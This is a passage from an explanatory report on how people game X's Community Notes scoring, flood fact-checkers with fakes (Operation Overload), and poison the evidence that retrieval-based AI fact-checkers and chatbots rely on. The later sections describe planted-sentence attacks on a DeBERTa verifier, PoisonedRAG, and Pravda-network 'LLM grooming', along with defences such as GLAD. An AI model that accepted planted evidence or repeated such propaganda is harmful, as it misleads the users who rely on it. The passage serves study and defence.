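- **f_u** is the rater's viewpoint and **f_n** is the note's slant. Both can be positive or negative. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

The software estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without being given the rater's politics, so two people who have usually liked the same notes get similar values of f_u. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Stanford University researchers and X staff, reports that the resulting scale usually corresponds to political orientation.

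X shows a note publicly if its i_n is above about 0.40 and its slant, f_n, is between −0.5 and 0.5. Notes that score below about −0.05 get the status "not helpful", and most of the rest stay at "needs more ratings". In January 2025, X was showing 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written, had judged 4.0% "not helpful" and had left 88.1% at "needs more ratings".

The software also penalises large values so that a few ratings don't affect its estimates too much. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the penalty on f_n (0.15 against 0.03). The software therefore attributes a note's good ratings mostly to viewpoint when viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain them.

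In this invented example, four notes have 70 ratings each, about the average for a note on X. The raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +0.5 and −0.5, and all have average leniency (i_u = 0).

| Who rated the note | "Helpful" ratings | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 from one camp | 70 | 0.86 | 0.35 | No |
| 35 from each camp, only one camp approving | 35 | 0.89 | 0.29 | No |
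| 35 from each camp, 25 in each approving | 50 | 0 | 0.47 | Yes |
| 35 from each camp, everyone approving | 70 | 0 | 0.72 | Yes |

The note in the first row has unanimous praise but doesn't appear. Its predicted rating is 0.17 + 0.35 + (0.5 × 0.86) = 0.95, close to the actual rating of 1, and the viewpoint term supplies more of that than i_n does. In the last row, the viewpoint term is no use, because any slant that raised the prediction for one camp would lower it for the other. Only i_n can explain the praise. With equal camps it works out as

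i_n = (average rating − 0.17) / 1.15

which gives 0.72 when everyone approves. The note in the third row passes even though 20 people disliked it, because its supporters come equally from both camps.

The real software estimates the raters' viewpoints and leniency at the same time as the notes' scores, and X applies further checks before showing a note.

### Accurate notes that never appear

The score measures agreement rather than truth, so an accurate correction that one camp rejects fails in the same way as a partisan insult. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and compared them with data on political views in 13 countries. Their conclusion is the title of their paper, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*.

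Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Their evidence was a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its totals. The governor, the agency and law enforcement disputed the claim. People and AI programs wrote notes correcting it, but no note won enough agreement to appear.

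Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, checked false election claims on X and found that 93.1% had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often a note was missing because nobody had written one, because it was awaiting ratings or because one camp had blocked it. The midterms were also the first nationwide US election for Meta's notes. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that these notes corrected some politicians but weren't always fact-checks.

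This makes manipulation hard to recognise, because a correction kept hidden by 50 people who coordinated against it looks much like one kept hidden by 50 people who sincerely disliked it.

### Simulated raters and the real code

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested X's published code on simulated ratings. They assigned each simulated note a true helpfulness and slant, and each simulated rater a leniency and viewpoint, then generated the ratings from these values. This let them compare the code's verdicts with the notes' true helpfulness, which nobody can do with real notes.

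In an easy test, 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, and the code wrongly hid only 1.3% of the helpful ones. Real volunteers rate only a tiny fraction of notes, so the main simulations copied X's uneven pattern, in which a few notes and raters account for many of the ratings. These simulations used 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1.8 million ratings. With honest raters and no polarisation, the code hid 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. The share was above 40% in most other conditions and above 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others.

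The code also published notes that fell short of the true threshold, but in the baseline condition the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones a perfect system would have chosen.

The researchers then added "bad raters", who judged most notes honestly but voted against helpful ones. When these raters opposed every helpful note and made up about 12% or more of all raters, the system hid all the helpful notes and showed only unhelpful ones.

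Other bad raters targeted only notes with one slant, as a party's supporters might. They began to have an effect when they made up about 5% of all raters, and at about 20% they hid every helpful note on the targeted side. They did not affect notes on the other side. A much smaller group could be enough if the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side. Depending on those conditions, hiding 90% of the targeted notes took 5% to 19% of raters.

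To stop this, X's code discards the ratings of anyone who agrees with the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked well against small groups. But a large enough group changes the verdicts, so its members appear to be reliable raters.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- One number describes each person's viewpoint, as in X's own model.
- Viewpoints, leniency and helpfulness follow bell curves, and the two political groups are the same size.
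- Honest raters follow X's equation with some random error, which the researchers tuned until about 60% of ratings were "helpful", as on X.
- Bad raters can tell which notes deserve to appear.
- Chance decides who is a bad rater, so they are spread across all the notes.

Truong and colleagues argue that a system should at least work on data that fit its own equation, and that real people would be harder for it because their views have more than one dimension. That is a fair point about the direction of the error, but 40% is still not an estimate of what X suppresses. The share depends heavily on how many notes have a true helpfulness just above 0.40, which nobody can observe, and the researchers acknowledge that several combinations of settings would reproduce the real mix of ratings. A study they cite provides better evidence about X itself. It found that 74% of misleading posts with an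 accurate note never displayed it.

The range of 5% to 20% is for suppressing one side's notes across the whole site. More than 1.15 million people had rated notes on X by June 2025, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 20% about 231,000, although fewer would be enough if many of the others had stopped rating. Few campaigns could recruit that many. A group that cared about only a few posts would make up a larger share of the raters on each, but the simulation did not test how many people it would need to suppress notes on those posts.

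### Weak notes near the threshold

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite aim, getting a poor note shown. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at X, and its lead author had been an intern there. X had an interest in the result, but the paper exposes a weakness in its product.

A bridging algorithm should resist ordinary vote-buying, because a thousand ratings from one camp have little effect. The researchers asked whether coordinated accounts could imitate agreement between camps, which they call "synthetic consensus". They used X's data from January 2025 to calculate, for each note less than two weeks old, the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift its score above 0.40. They did this on their own computers and never rated a real note on X.

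| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could lift above 0.40 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 ("not helpful") | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The higher figure in each row applies if the accounts could imitate a wider range of viewpoints. The paper's headline result, "up to 10.7%", is the higher figure for the lower half.

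None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected was vulnerable, and very few in the lowest quarter were. Most of the vulnerable notes were already fairly close to appearing. "Lower-quality" means only that a note had a low score. Some of these notes were probably accurate corrections that one camp disliked, so the 10.7% isn't the share of false notes that someone could get published.

The researchers also found that a flaw in the mathematics can, in unusual cases, cause a "not helpful" rating to raise a note's score. Even honest critics could therefore occasionally help a note they want to stop.

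### What the test left out

The calculation covered only the core equation. X has several other protections, and the paper describes how they would interfere with manipulation:

- One looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways. X can drop their ratings or recalculate the score without them.
- Another recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back a note that depends too much on them.
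- A third requires at least four more "helpful" than "not helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
- X also waits for more ratings before it settles the status of a note that has only provisionally passed.

Selvam and colleagues expect the search for similar raters to be the most relevant protection, because a group becomes easier to detect with each note it works on together. They expect the minimum for each side to add little. The true figure for X as a whole is probably below 10.7%, but it's unclear by how much, because they didn't measure how many of the vulnerable notes any of these protections would have stopped.

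The test also assumed that nobody else would rate the note. Once a note appears publicly, far more people see it, and honest raters may vote a bad one back down, though perhaps too late if an election is near.

### How X repaired it

Volunteers can rate any note, so a group can choose which one to target. X also requests ratings from volunteers through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. To counter manipulation, the software now calculates a second score from only the requested ratings, and X doesn't show the note if that score differs too much from the ordinary one. Manipulators can still rate the note they're targeting, but they can't easily get X to request their ratings.

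Selvam and colleagues used a simple cost model to estimate the benefit. Before the repair, pushing one vulnerable note over the threshold would have cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for keeping ten accounts with verified phone numbers. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, a group would need a hundred times as many accounts to have the same number in the sample, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. That would deter a prankster but not a well-funded political campaign. A campaign could also spread the cost by using the same accounts on several notes, though this would make detection more likely.

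The hundredfold increase is a calculation for a hypothetical sampling rate, not a result from X. X deployed the repair before publication, so the manipulation in the paper should now be harder. How well it works in practice remains unknown, and the paper doesn't report how many notes the repair has blocked, how many of those deserved blocking, or whether anyone has evaded it.

The repair can stop a note from appearing but can't restore one that a group has voted down, although the researchers say that coordinated accounts could lower scores as well as raise them. It may also hide a few more good notes if the volunteers X happened to ask disagreed with everyone else. This effect is worth measuring because the system already seems to hide many helpful notes.

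After these tests, in late 2025, X also added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings once the main model has considered them, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). Showing notes sooner helps readers, but a verdict based on fewer ratings may also take fewer ratings to change.

### Five accounts in the 2024 British election

The best-documented case of apparent manipulation was an attempt to hide notes. Indicator identified five X accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK general election to protect 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party and its candidates.

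The group voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. It also regularly wrote in notes of its own that the posts needed no correction, sometimes in exactly the same words. Two of the accounts were active almost exclusively during the election. Corrections on the 84 posts lost their "helpful" status more often than usual, which hid them from readers.

It is unknown who ran the accounts. The Conservative Party, the Labour Party and X did not answer Indicator's questions before publication. Keen supporters could have organised this without the party's knowledge, and one person could have run all five accounts. The group was sometimes right that a post needed no correction, and some notes survived its votes.

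The evidence for coordination is strong, because independent volunteers would rarely write identical text on the same posts. The evidence that the group made the notes disappear is weaker. Five votes can matter when a note is just above the threshold, but other Conservative supporters were surely rating the same notes. A prime minister's posts during an election also attract disputes in which raters tend to stop agreeing even when nobody organises them.

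Because X's code and data are open, anyone can remove the five accounts' ratings, run the scoring again and see which notes would have stayed up. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes a larger experiment of this kind. Removing the 10,000 most active raters, less than 1% of the total, changed the status of many notes, especially those with a "not helpful" verdict. Those raters may all be sincere, but the result shows how much influence a small, active group can have.

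Other attempts have been public. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* reports that a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of its own misleading posts on X.

### Why displayed notes disappear

Chuai and colleagues found that notes often disappear after X has shown them. Of 43,782 notes that appeared between December 2022 and June 2024, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost the status that made them visible.

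Most of this could happen without manipulation. X continues to collect ratings after a note appears, and the first ones may not be representative. Suppose a note's true score is 0.38. Favorable early ratings lift it to 0.41, X shows it, and later ratings bring it back down. Some notes also deserve to disappear because they contain a mistake or new facts have emerged.

The researchers also found signs of partisanship. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. Raters whose past votes resembled the note writer's became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed with the writer became more negative. This split was widest for notes that later disappeared. Notes on political and health posts, and on posts by accounts with many followers, disappeared more often than others.

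When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without ratings from people who usually disagreed with the writer, the lost notes' scores rose the most. They conclude that polarised or strategic voting explains the losses better than poor quality does. That is plausible, but removing a note's most likely critics will tend to raise its score whether or not the critics were right. The researchers also say they can't use their data to distinguish between personal bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

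The 30.2% figure is therefore most useful as a baseline. An investigator who suspects a campaign should compare the notes it targeted with notes on similar posts by equally prominent politicians, and look for signs of coordination such as the copied text in the British case.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs write notes, though human volunteers still rate them. According to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the programs wrote 7.4% of all notes between then and March 2026, and X showed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of notes by people.

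X's own program, the Community Writer, proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those that X displayed. DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists, reports that the program's six accounts wrote 55% of displayed notes in September and more than 90% of all AI notes. About 9% of their notes earned "helpful" status, counting deleted notes, so their large share of displayed notes comes from volume rather than an unusually high success rate.

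The extra notes have improved coverage. The number of notes displayed each day grew by 86% in about a year, and in June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human-written alternative. But Community Notes was supposed to take these judgments away from the company, and X now writes most of the notes its users see. If its program has a blind spot or a political slant, the same error could appear in thousands of drafts. Raters can reject bad notes, but it is harder for them to notice when a note is missing.

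AI also puts more pressure on the volunteers' time. Among notes waiting for a verdict, 54% have fewer than the ten or so ratings they need to appear. A manipulator could try to exhaust raters with a flood of machine-written notes, much as fake reviews use up moderators' time. X limits this by requiring AI writers to pass quality checks and by tying their daily quota, at most 500 notes, to how often raters approve their work. The Community Writer also deletes its drafts when early ratings are poor. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings in June, far less than its share of notes.

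### Should a detector's code be public?

X publishes the scoring code for Community Notes and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings. A would-be manipulator can use them to study how the system scores notes and which ones are close to the threshold. Selvam and colleagues say that this preparation takes almost no resources and that X can't make it much harder without giving up its commitment to openness.

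The same openness made nearly all the research above possible. Truong and colleagues needed the code, Chuai and colleagues needed both the code and the ratings, and the Stanford researchers used both to find a weakness that X then repaired. Other outsiders have proposed improvements. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), for example, describes a scoring model that also estimates how informative each rater is, so that careless or strategic ratings count for less.

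Yelp has better reasons than X to keep its scoring secret, because its filter probably relies on private signals. Community Notes relies mainly on ratings, which X can publish, so outsiders can recalculate a note's score and see why the note failed. X also has more need to prove that nobody has tampered with the system, because it claims that Community Notes represents people across the political divide.

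The repair suggests how to protect an open detector. Its rule is public, but a manipulator who knows the rule still can't choose whom X will ask for a rating. Protections that depend on chance or on scarce accounts remain almost as effective when everyone can read the code. One that depends on keeping its exact threshold secret would fail as soon as someone worked the threshold out, which people can do by trial and error even against a closed system.

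Publishing the code has probably done more good than harm so far, though the evidence is lopsided because researchers publish their successes, while a manipulator who used the code well would keep quiet. X could strengthen the case by reporting how many notes the repair blocks each month and having independent reviewers judge a sample of those notes.

Meta's version uses the same core method as X's, so manipulators can learn about the method's weaknesses from X's code and the research on it. But Meta gave outsiders no access to its own code or data when Truong and colleagues did their study, and Selvam and colleagues describe a repair only at X. Researchers can't tell whether Meta's notes have the same weakness, or whether anyone has already exploited it.

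## Fact-checkers flooded with fakes, and AI fact-checkers given planted evidence

Facebook can label copies of a false claim only after a fact-checker has rated one of them, and Community Notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. A propagandist can therefore target the fact-checkers instead of rewording a story until a classifier passes it. Few organisations do this work. The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026) draws on answers from 141 organisations in 71 countries, which make up 77.5% of the network's signatories, so the whole network has only about 182.

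Automated fact-checkers rely on the documents they read. If someone plants false documents where a fact-checker looks for evidence, it may reach the wrong verdict even though the claim's wording hasn't changed.

### Operation Overload

From August 2023, a pro-Russian campaign emailed fact-checkers and mentioned them on X, asking them to verify suspicious photos, videos and screenshots. The campaign had made the fakes itself. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* describes the campaign, which other researchers call Matryoshka or Storm-1679. CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, investigated it with the nonprofit Reset Tech and more than 20 fact-checking organisations.

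The fakes often came in sets that seemed to confirm one another. *Operation Overload Activity Update September 2024* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and Kuster, 2024) describes a set that followed the crash of an American-donated F-16 in Ukraine on 26 August 2024. A week later, fact-checkers received a doctored photo of graffiti showing a smoking F-16 and fake Instagram posts in which Fox News, the New York Post and CNN appeared to cover it. The operators also posed on Bluesky as real people who did not yet have accounts there, including political candidates and university staff, according to *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026).

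The campaign grew quickly. The table combines CheckFirst's counts with those in Gilbert's WIRED article, *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*.

| | Up to mid-2024 | September 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Different fakes recorded | 230 | 587 |
| Videos among them | 150 | 367 |
| Emails collected | Over 200 | Over 700 |
| Known targets | Over 800 organisations, through nearly 2,400 posts on X | Over 240 email recipients |

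The first column covers about a year and the second about nine months, so output rose from roughly 19 fakes a month to 65. The researchers attribute the increase to free AI tools for making images and cloning voices.

The total number of emails is much less certain. Atanasova and colleagues estimated 71,000 between January and September 2024 by multiplying the number of emails CheckFirst had received by 245, the number of addresses on a list the operators used. This assumes that every address received every email. Gilbert's later figure of "up to 170,000" is about what the same method would give for 700 emails and 240 recipients.

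Researchers suspect that the operators wanted to waste fact-checkers' time, a tactic that Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* calls flooding. They suspect the operators also wanted publicity, since an article that debunks a fake also shows it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. CheckFirst found more than 250 fact-checks or other debunks that mentioned the campaign's fakes by mid-2024, slightly more than one for each fake. It concluded that the campaign had achieved its goals in its first months. Some of those articles probably helped readers who had already seen a fake, but the campaign had aimed much of its material at the fact-checkers.

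### Why the emails became less effective

The time a newsroom loses depends on how quickly its staff recognise the emails. An organisation that received all 700 would have had about 18 a week. Investigating each one for four hours would take 72 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs, while recognising and deleting each one in a minute would take 18 minutes a week.

Fact-checkers in the Balkans seem to have moved from the first situation towards the second. *Operation Overload in SEE*, by the regional fact-checking group SEE Check, reports that staff at the Croatian organisation Faktograf at first took the emails for genuine inquiries, but became suspicious when attachments and links to Telegram groups appeared. A Montenegrin fact-checker said that "every wasted minute could have been spent much more productively", although the emails had not disrupted the newsroom's work overall. Fact-checkers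 then warned one another, gave examples to CheckFirst and learned to ignore the messages.

The emails were fairly easy to recognise in that region because they always came in English, used words like "scandal" and "shock", and contained many links. An English-language newsroom might find them harder to separate from readers' messages. A newsroom that deletes all similar emails could also miss a genuine tip, and nobody is counting these false positives. A Serbian fact-checker told SEE Check that staff who are used to harmless links may eventually click on one that installs spyware.

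Platforms also became better at removing the posts. *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) covers about 300 accounts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, linked to the campaign in the second quarter of 2025. X had removed 73% of the posts in the sample, up from 20% in the previous quarter. TikTok and Bluesky had each removed more than 90%.

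These rates may overstate how much of the campaign the platforms caught. ISD found the accounts partly by looking for stolen logos, AI voice-overs and suspected bot networks, and platforms can look for the same signs. Less obvious accounts could have escaped both ISD and the platforms. ISD also doesn't report how long the posts stayed up. Removing a post from X doesn't stop an email that describes it.

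There was little sign that the remaining posts reached real people. Bluesky posts averaged less than one like, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which suggests someone had bought the likes. Gilbert reports that videos from 13 TikTok accounts had 3 million views before the platform limited their reach, but ISD thinks bots produced most or all of the engagement on TikTok and X.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what fact-checkers should publish. CheckFirst advises them to explain the wider campaign whenever they discuss one of its fakes. ISD recommends covering the campaign only if real users engage with its posts, its tactics change, or a large dataset would help platforms find more of its posts. ISD's rule gives the campaign's operators less publicity, but someone still has to find out how far a fake has spread before deciding to ignore it.

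### The campaign in 2026

The campaign continued despite exposure and removals. The German research organisation CeMAS reports 141 different videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August (Meyer 2026, *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen*). The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of murder, corruption and addiction, among other things. That is about 70 videos a month on German elections alone, compared with about 41 a month on all subjects in 2024–25. The comparison is rough because different teams made the two counts.

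The operators also targeted the American midterms. Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, reports 16 videos in which celebrities appeared to tell people not to vote for Democrats. In November the operators turned to Spain's parliamentary election. According to UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia’s Matryoshka Campaign, Designed to Sway Spanish Voters Ahead of Elections*, the fakes imitated El País, Reuters and other news organisations, and blamed Spain's housing crisis on sanctions against Russia and support for Ukraine. Euronews, which the fakes also imitated, covered the campaign in *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026), five days before the vote.

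Meyer still lists tagging and emailing fact-checkers among the campaign's typical tactics. But the 2026 counts measure the number of fakes, and even a large number may take up little time if fact-checkers recognise the source at once. A better measure would be the hours that fact-checking organisations spend on the campaign's material each month, including the time they take to decide that an item isn't worth checking.

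### How an AI fact-checker uses evidence

An automated fact-checker has no inbox to flood, and it can check a claim in seconds. Many such systems use retrieval, which means that they search for relevant documents and then judge the claim against them. Suppose a post claims that a minister owns a villa in Dubai. Like the programs that match copied images, the software compares lists of numbers, but here each list represents the meaning of the claim or of a sentence in a large collection. It uses cosine similarity:

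similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. Sentences with similar meanings score close to 1. The software gives the highest-scoring sentences, perhaps ten, to a language model called the verifier, which classifies them as supporting or contradicting the claim.

Similarity shows whether a sentence is about the same subject as the claim, but not whether it is true. A land registry entry and an invented newspaper report about the villa might score equally well. A planted sentence therefore has to be similar enough to the claim for the search to find it and plausible enough for the verifier to accept it.

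### A test with planted evidence

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested how such sentences affect a fact-checker's accuracy. It used two collections of claims with evidence from real web reports. RAWFC has 1,612 training claims, about 248,000 evidence sentences and three possible verdicts: true, false and half true. LIAR-RAW has 10,065 training claims, about 627,000 sentences and six verdicts, ranging from true to "pants on fire".

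The language model Gemma 3 12B wrote five plausible but misleading sentences for each training claim, to push the verifier towards a wrong verdict. These sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC evidence and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW evidence. The researchers tried two search models, one with 137 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion. The verifier was DeBERTa, which is older and much smaller than the language models behind current chatbots.

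The planted sentences appeared far more often in the search results than in the collections as a whole. In the worst case, on LIAR-RAW, they made up 35.2% of the top ten results, and the verifier's F1 score fell by 46.9%. That figure comes from a single training run. The next table gives averages over five runs and the results of GLAD, the researchers' own defence.

| Collection and search model | F1, clean evidence | F1, planted evidence | F1 with GLAD | Loss recovered |
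|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, smaller model | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | All |
| RAWFC, larger model | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, smaller model | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 73% |
| LIAR-RAW, larger model | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 80% |

On LIAR-RAW, planting evidence roughly halved an already low score, leaving the verifier no better than random guessing among six verdicts. On RAWFC, the score fell by only about 7%, about as much as it varied between training runs. Qazi and colleagues think the loss was larger on LIAR-RAW partly because its six verdicts are close together, so a small shift is enough to cause an error. But LIAR-RAW also had more than twice RAWFC's proportion of planted sentences, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

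The researchers planted sentences only in the verifier's training evidence, then tested it on new claims with clean evidence. The loss therefore shows the effect of training on bad examples, and probably arose because the verifier had seen many true claims paired with evidence against them. It doesn't show how often a well-trained system would be misled by a false page it found while checking a claim. PoisonedRAG, an earlier experiment that Qazi and colleagues cite, is closer to that situation. Five planted passages per question made GPT-4 give the attacker's chosen answer in 90% to 99% of cases, but GPT-4 is now several generations old.

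GLAD retrieves 20 sentences for each claim and discards the ten that look most suspicious:

suspicion = 0.5 × G + 0.5 × V

G is high when a sentence differs in meaning from the other retrieved sentences, and V is high when it differs in vocabulary. The idea is that genuine reports of the same event tend to agree, while a planted sentence has to contradict them.

GLAD caught 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. It discards ten of the 20 sentences it retrieves, so discarding ten at random would have caught 50%. If seven of the 20 were planted and GLAD caught 70% of them, it would also discard about five of the 13 genuine ones. Losing genuine evidence did little harm in the tests, where GLAD changed the F1 score on clean collections by at most 0.012, less than the variation between runs.

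Other filters did worse. RAGDefender, which its developers had tested mainly on clumsier planted text, caught only 27% to 38% of the planted sentences. On RAWFC with the smaller search model, it made the fact-checker slightly worse, lowering the F1 score from 0.519 to 0.507. Filtering by vocabulary alone was worse still, because it removed mostly genuine sentences, but adding vocabulary to a filter based on meaning did improve the results.

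The attacker in these tests didn't know about GLAD. Qazi and colleagues consider the most urgent next step to be testing it against an attacker who does. GLAD also depends on genuine sentences outnumbering planted ones. If one local newspaper has covered an event and 15 propaganda sites have published the same false account, the newspaper's report will look like the outlier.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

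A Russian-aligned group of websites, known as the Pravda network or Portal Kombat, may create such imbalances on a large scale. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on the development of a European language model, the network included over 190 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the articles, so some researchers think the sites exist mainly to influence AI models, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

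Grooming could work if developers include the articles in a model's training data, or if a chatbot finds them when it searches the web for an answer. The second route is more like planting evidence for a fact-checker, and it can affect a chatbot even if its training data were clean.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, according to Lawfare. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in what they call a small-scale analysis. They report in Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* that 5% of the answers contained false claims and 8% referred to Pravda websites, mostly to debunk them.

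Alyukov and colleagues blame chatbots' references to Pravda sites on "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The references came mainly in answers to questions that mainstream outlets had barely covered. The chatbots could search the web or not, as in ordinary use. One question of the kind NewsGuard had asked, about whether President Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social, produced no Pravda references at all. Their test came later and may have been easier on that question, because the publicity around NewsGuard's audit had by then produced more corrections for chatbots to find.

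Newer audits also disagree.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims that the Pravda network had spread | About 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | A mixture, including obscure subjects | 5% contained false claims |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation | About 17% supported the claim and 31% used it without naming its origin |
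| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Kremlin narratives and general questions about Ukraine | Much less repetition than earlier audits suggested |

According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The models directly rebutted the claims in 52% of answers. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a related finding by Reporters Without Borders.

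The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rates. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects where it had already found a data void, so the 70% shows how the models perform in those conditions rather than how often ordinary users receive false answers. It also counts "contested" claims, some of which may turn out to be true, together with false ones.

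The newest and most reassuring results come from *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), which reports that leading chatbots repeat or cite Kremlin propaganda rarely compared with what earlier work suggested. This held even when the questions were about narratives the Kremlin was promoting, and more so when they were general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro, who built a system to test models on a large scale, think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because those audits used too few questions and models.

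Small samples can't be the whole explanation. A small random sample is as likely to give too low a rate as too high a one, and Demos's sample of 3,000 answers was not small. How auditors choose their questions probably matters more. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of its answers about data voids and in 2% of its other answers. An audit would find an overall rate of 2.7% if 1% of its questions concerned data voids, and 36% if half of them did. The same chatbot could therefore produce results close to either side's. The Russia-focused site Riddle also argues that NewsGuard's findings and those of the data-void researchers are compatible.

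For the average user, the large-scale result is probably the better guide. But someone who asks a chatbot about a strange claim they have just seen on X is more likely than average to be asking about a data void, because fact-checkers may not have checked the claim yet. Auditors could measure this risk by collecting new false claims as they appear and asking chatbots about each one after an hour, a day and a week.

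This also complicates ISD's advice to ignore fakes that few people have seen. A debunk gives the operators publicity, but it also gives chatbots a reliable source. Fact-checkers could publish short entries in a database that search engines and AI companies can read, without writing a news story about each fake. Even short entries would take time, though, and Operation Overload tries to waste fact-checkers' time.

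### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to exclude known propaganda sites. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other EU-sanctioned domains from their model's training data. This doesn't affect what a chatbot later finds on the web, so GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list for web searches too. The list needs updating because a network with more than 190 sites can easily open another. But a total ban would also stop a chatbot from citing a propaganda site to show where a false claim came from, and most of the Pravda references in Alyukov and colleagues' study did this.

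Source weighting is less drastic. In this invented example, a search finds eight Pravda articles that support a claim and two news agency reports that contradict it. Counting them equally gives 8 to 2 in favour of the claim. Weighting each Pravda article at 0.05 and each agency report at 0.9 gives 1.8 to 0.4 against it. Weighting disadvantages honest sources without a reputation, such as a new local news site that is the first to report a real scandal. It also fails when a manipulator gets false material onto a site that looks trustworthy, which Demos identified as a growing tactic.

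A system can also cross-check a claim by requiring two or more sources to confirm it independently. It has to recognise copies, because 50 sites that republish one article are still one source. That is difficult when AI has rewritten each copy. Cross-checking also rejects true reports that only one journalist has been able to confirm.

If the remaining evidence is too weak, the system can decline to give a verdict, but this lowers coverage, the share of questions that receive an answer. For example, suppose people ask 1,000 questions, of which 100 concern data voids. The system gets 70% of those 100 wrong and 2% of the other 900.

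| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 88 | 100% |
| Decline questions about data voids | 900 | 18 | 90% |
| Also require two independent reliable sources | 810 | 8 | 81% |

The first restriction prevents 70 wrong answers and loses 30 correct ones, which is probably worthwhile. The second prevents only 10 more wrong answers and loses 80 correct ones. The second restriction might make sense for claims about voting or medicine, where an error can do serious harm, but not for every question. A real system would also have to recognise a data void, and would sometimes get this wrong.

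A chatbot that declines to judge a claim can still help by explaining that it found no reliable source and showing who has made the claim. It could also pass questions it is asked often to human fact-checkers. However, the people behind Operation Overload could then ask it about their own fakes thousands of times to waste fact-checkers' time, so the system would need to discount requests from new or coordinated accounts.

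## Fake-review law in the United States and the United Kingdom

Platforms can make fakes less profitable by removing them sooner. Governments can make them less profitable by raising the expected penalty, which is q × F in the net-gain formula (the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size). They can also fine platforms that do too little about fakes, giving them a reason to pay for better detection. The American rule penalises businesses that write, buy or sell fake reviews. British law does too, but it also makes sites that publish reviews responsible for looking for fakes.

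### The American rule

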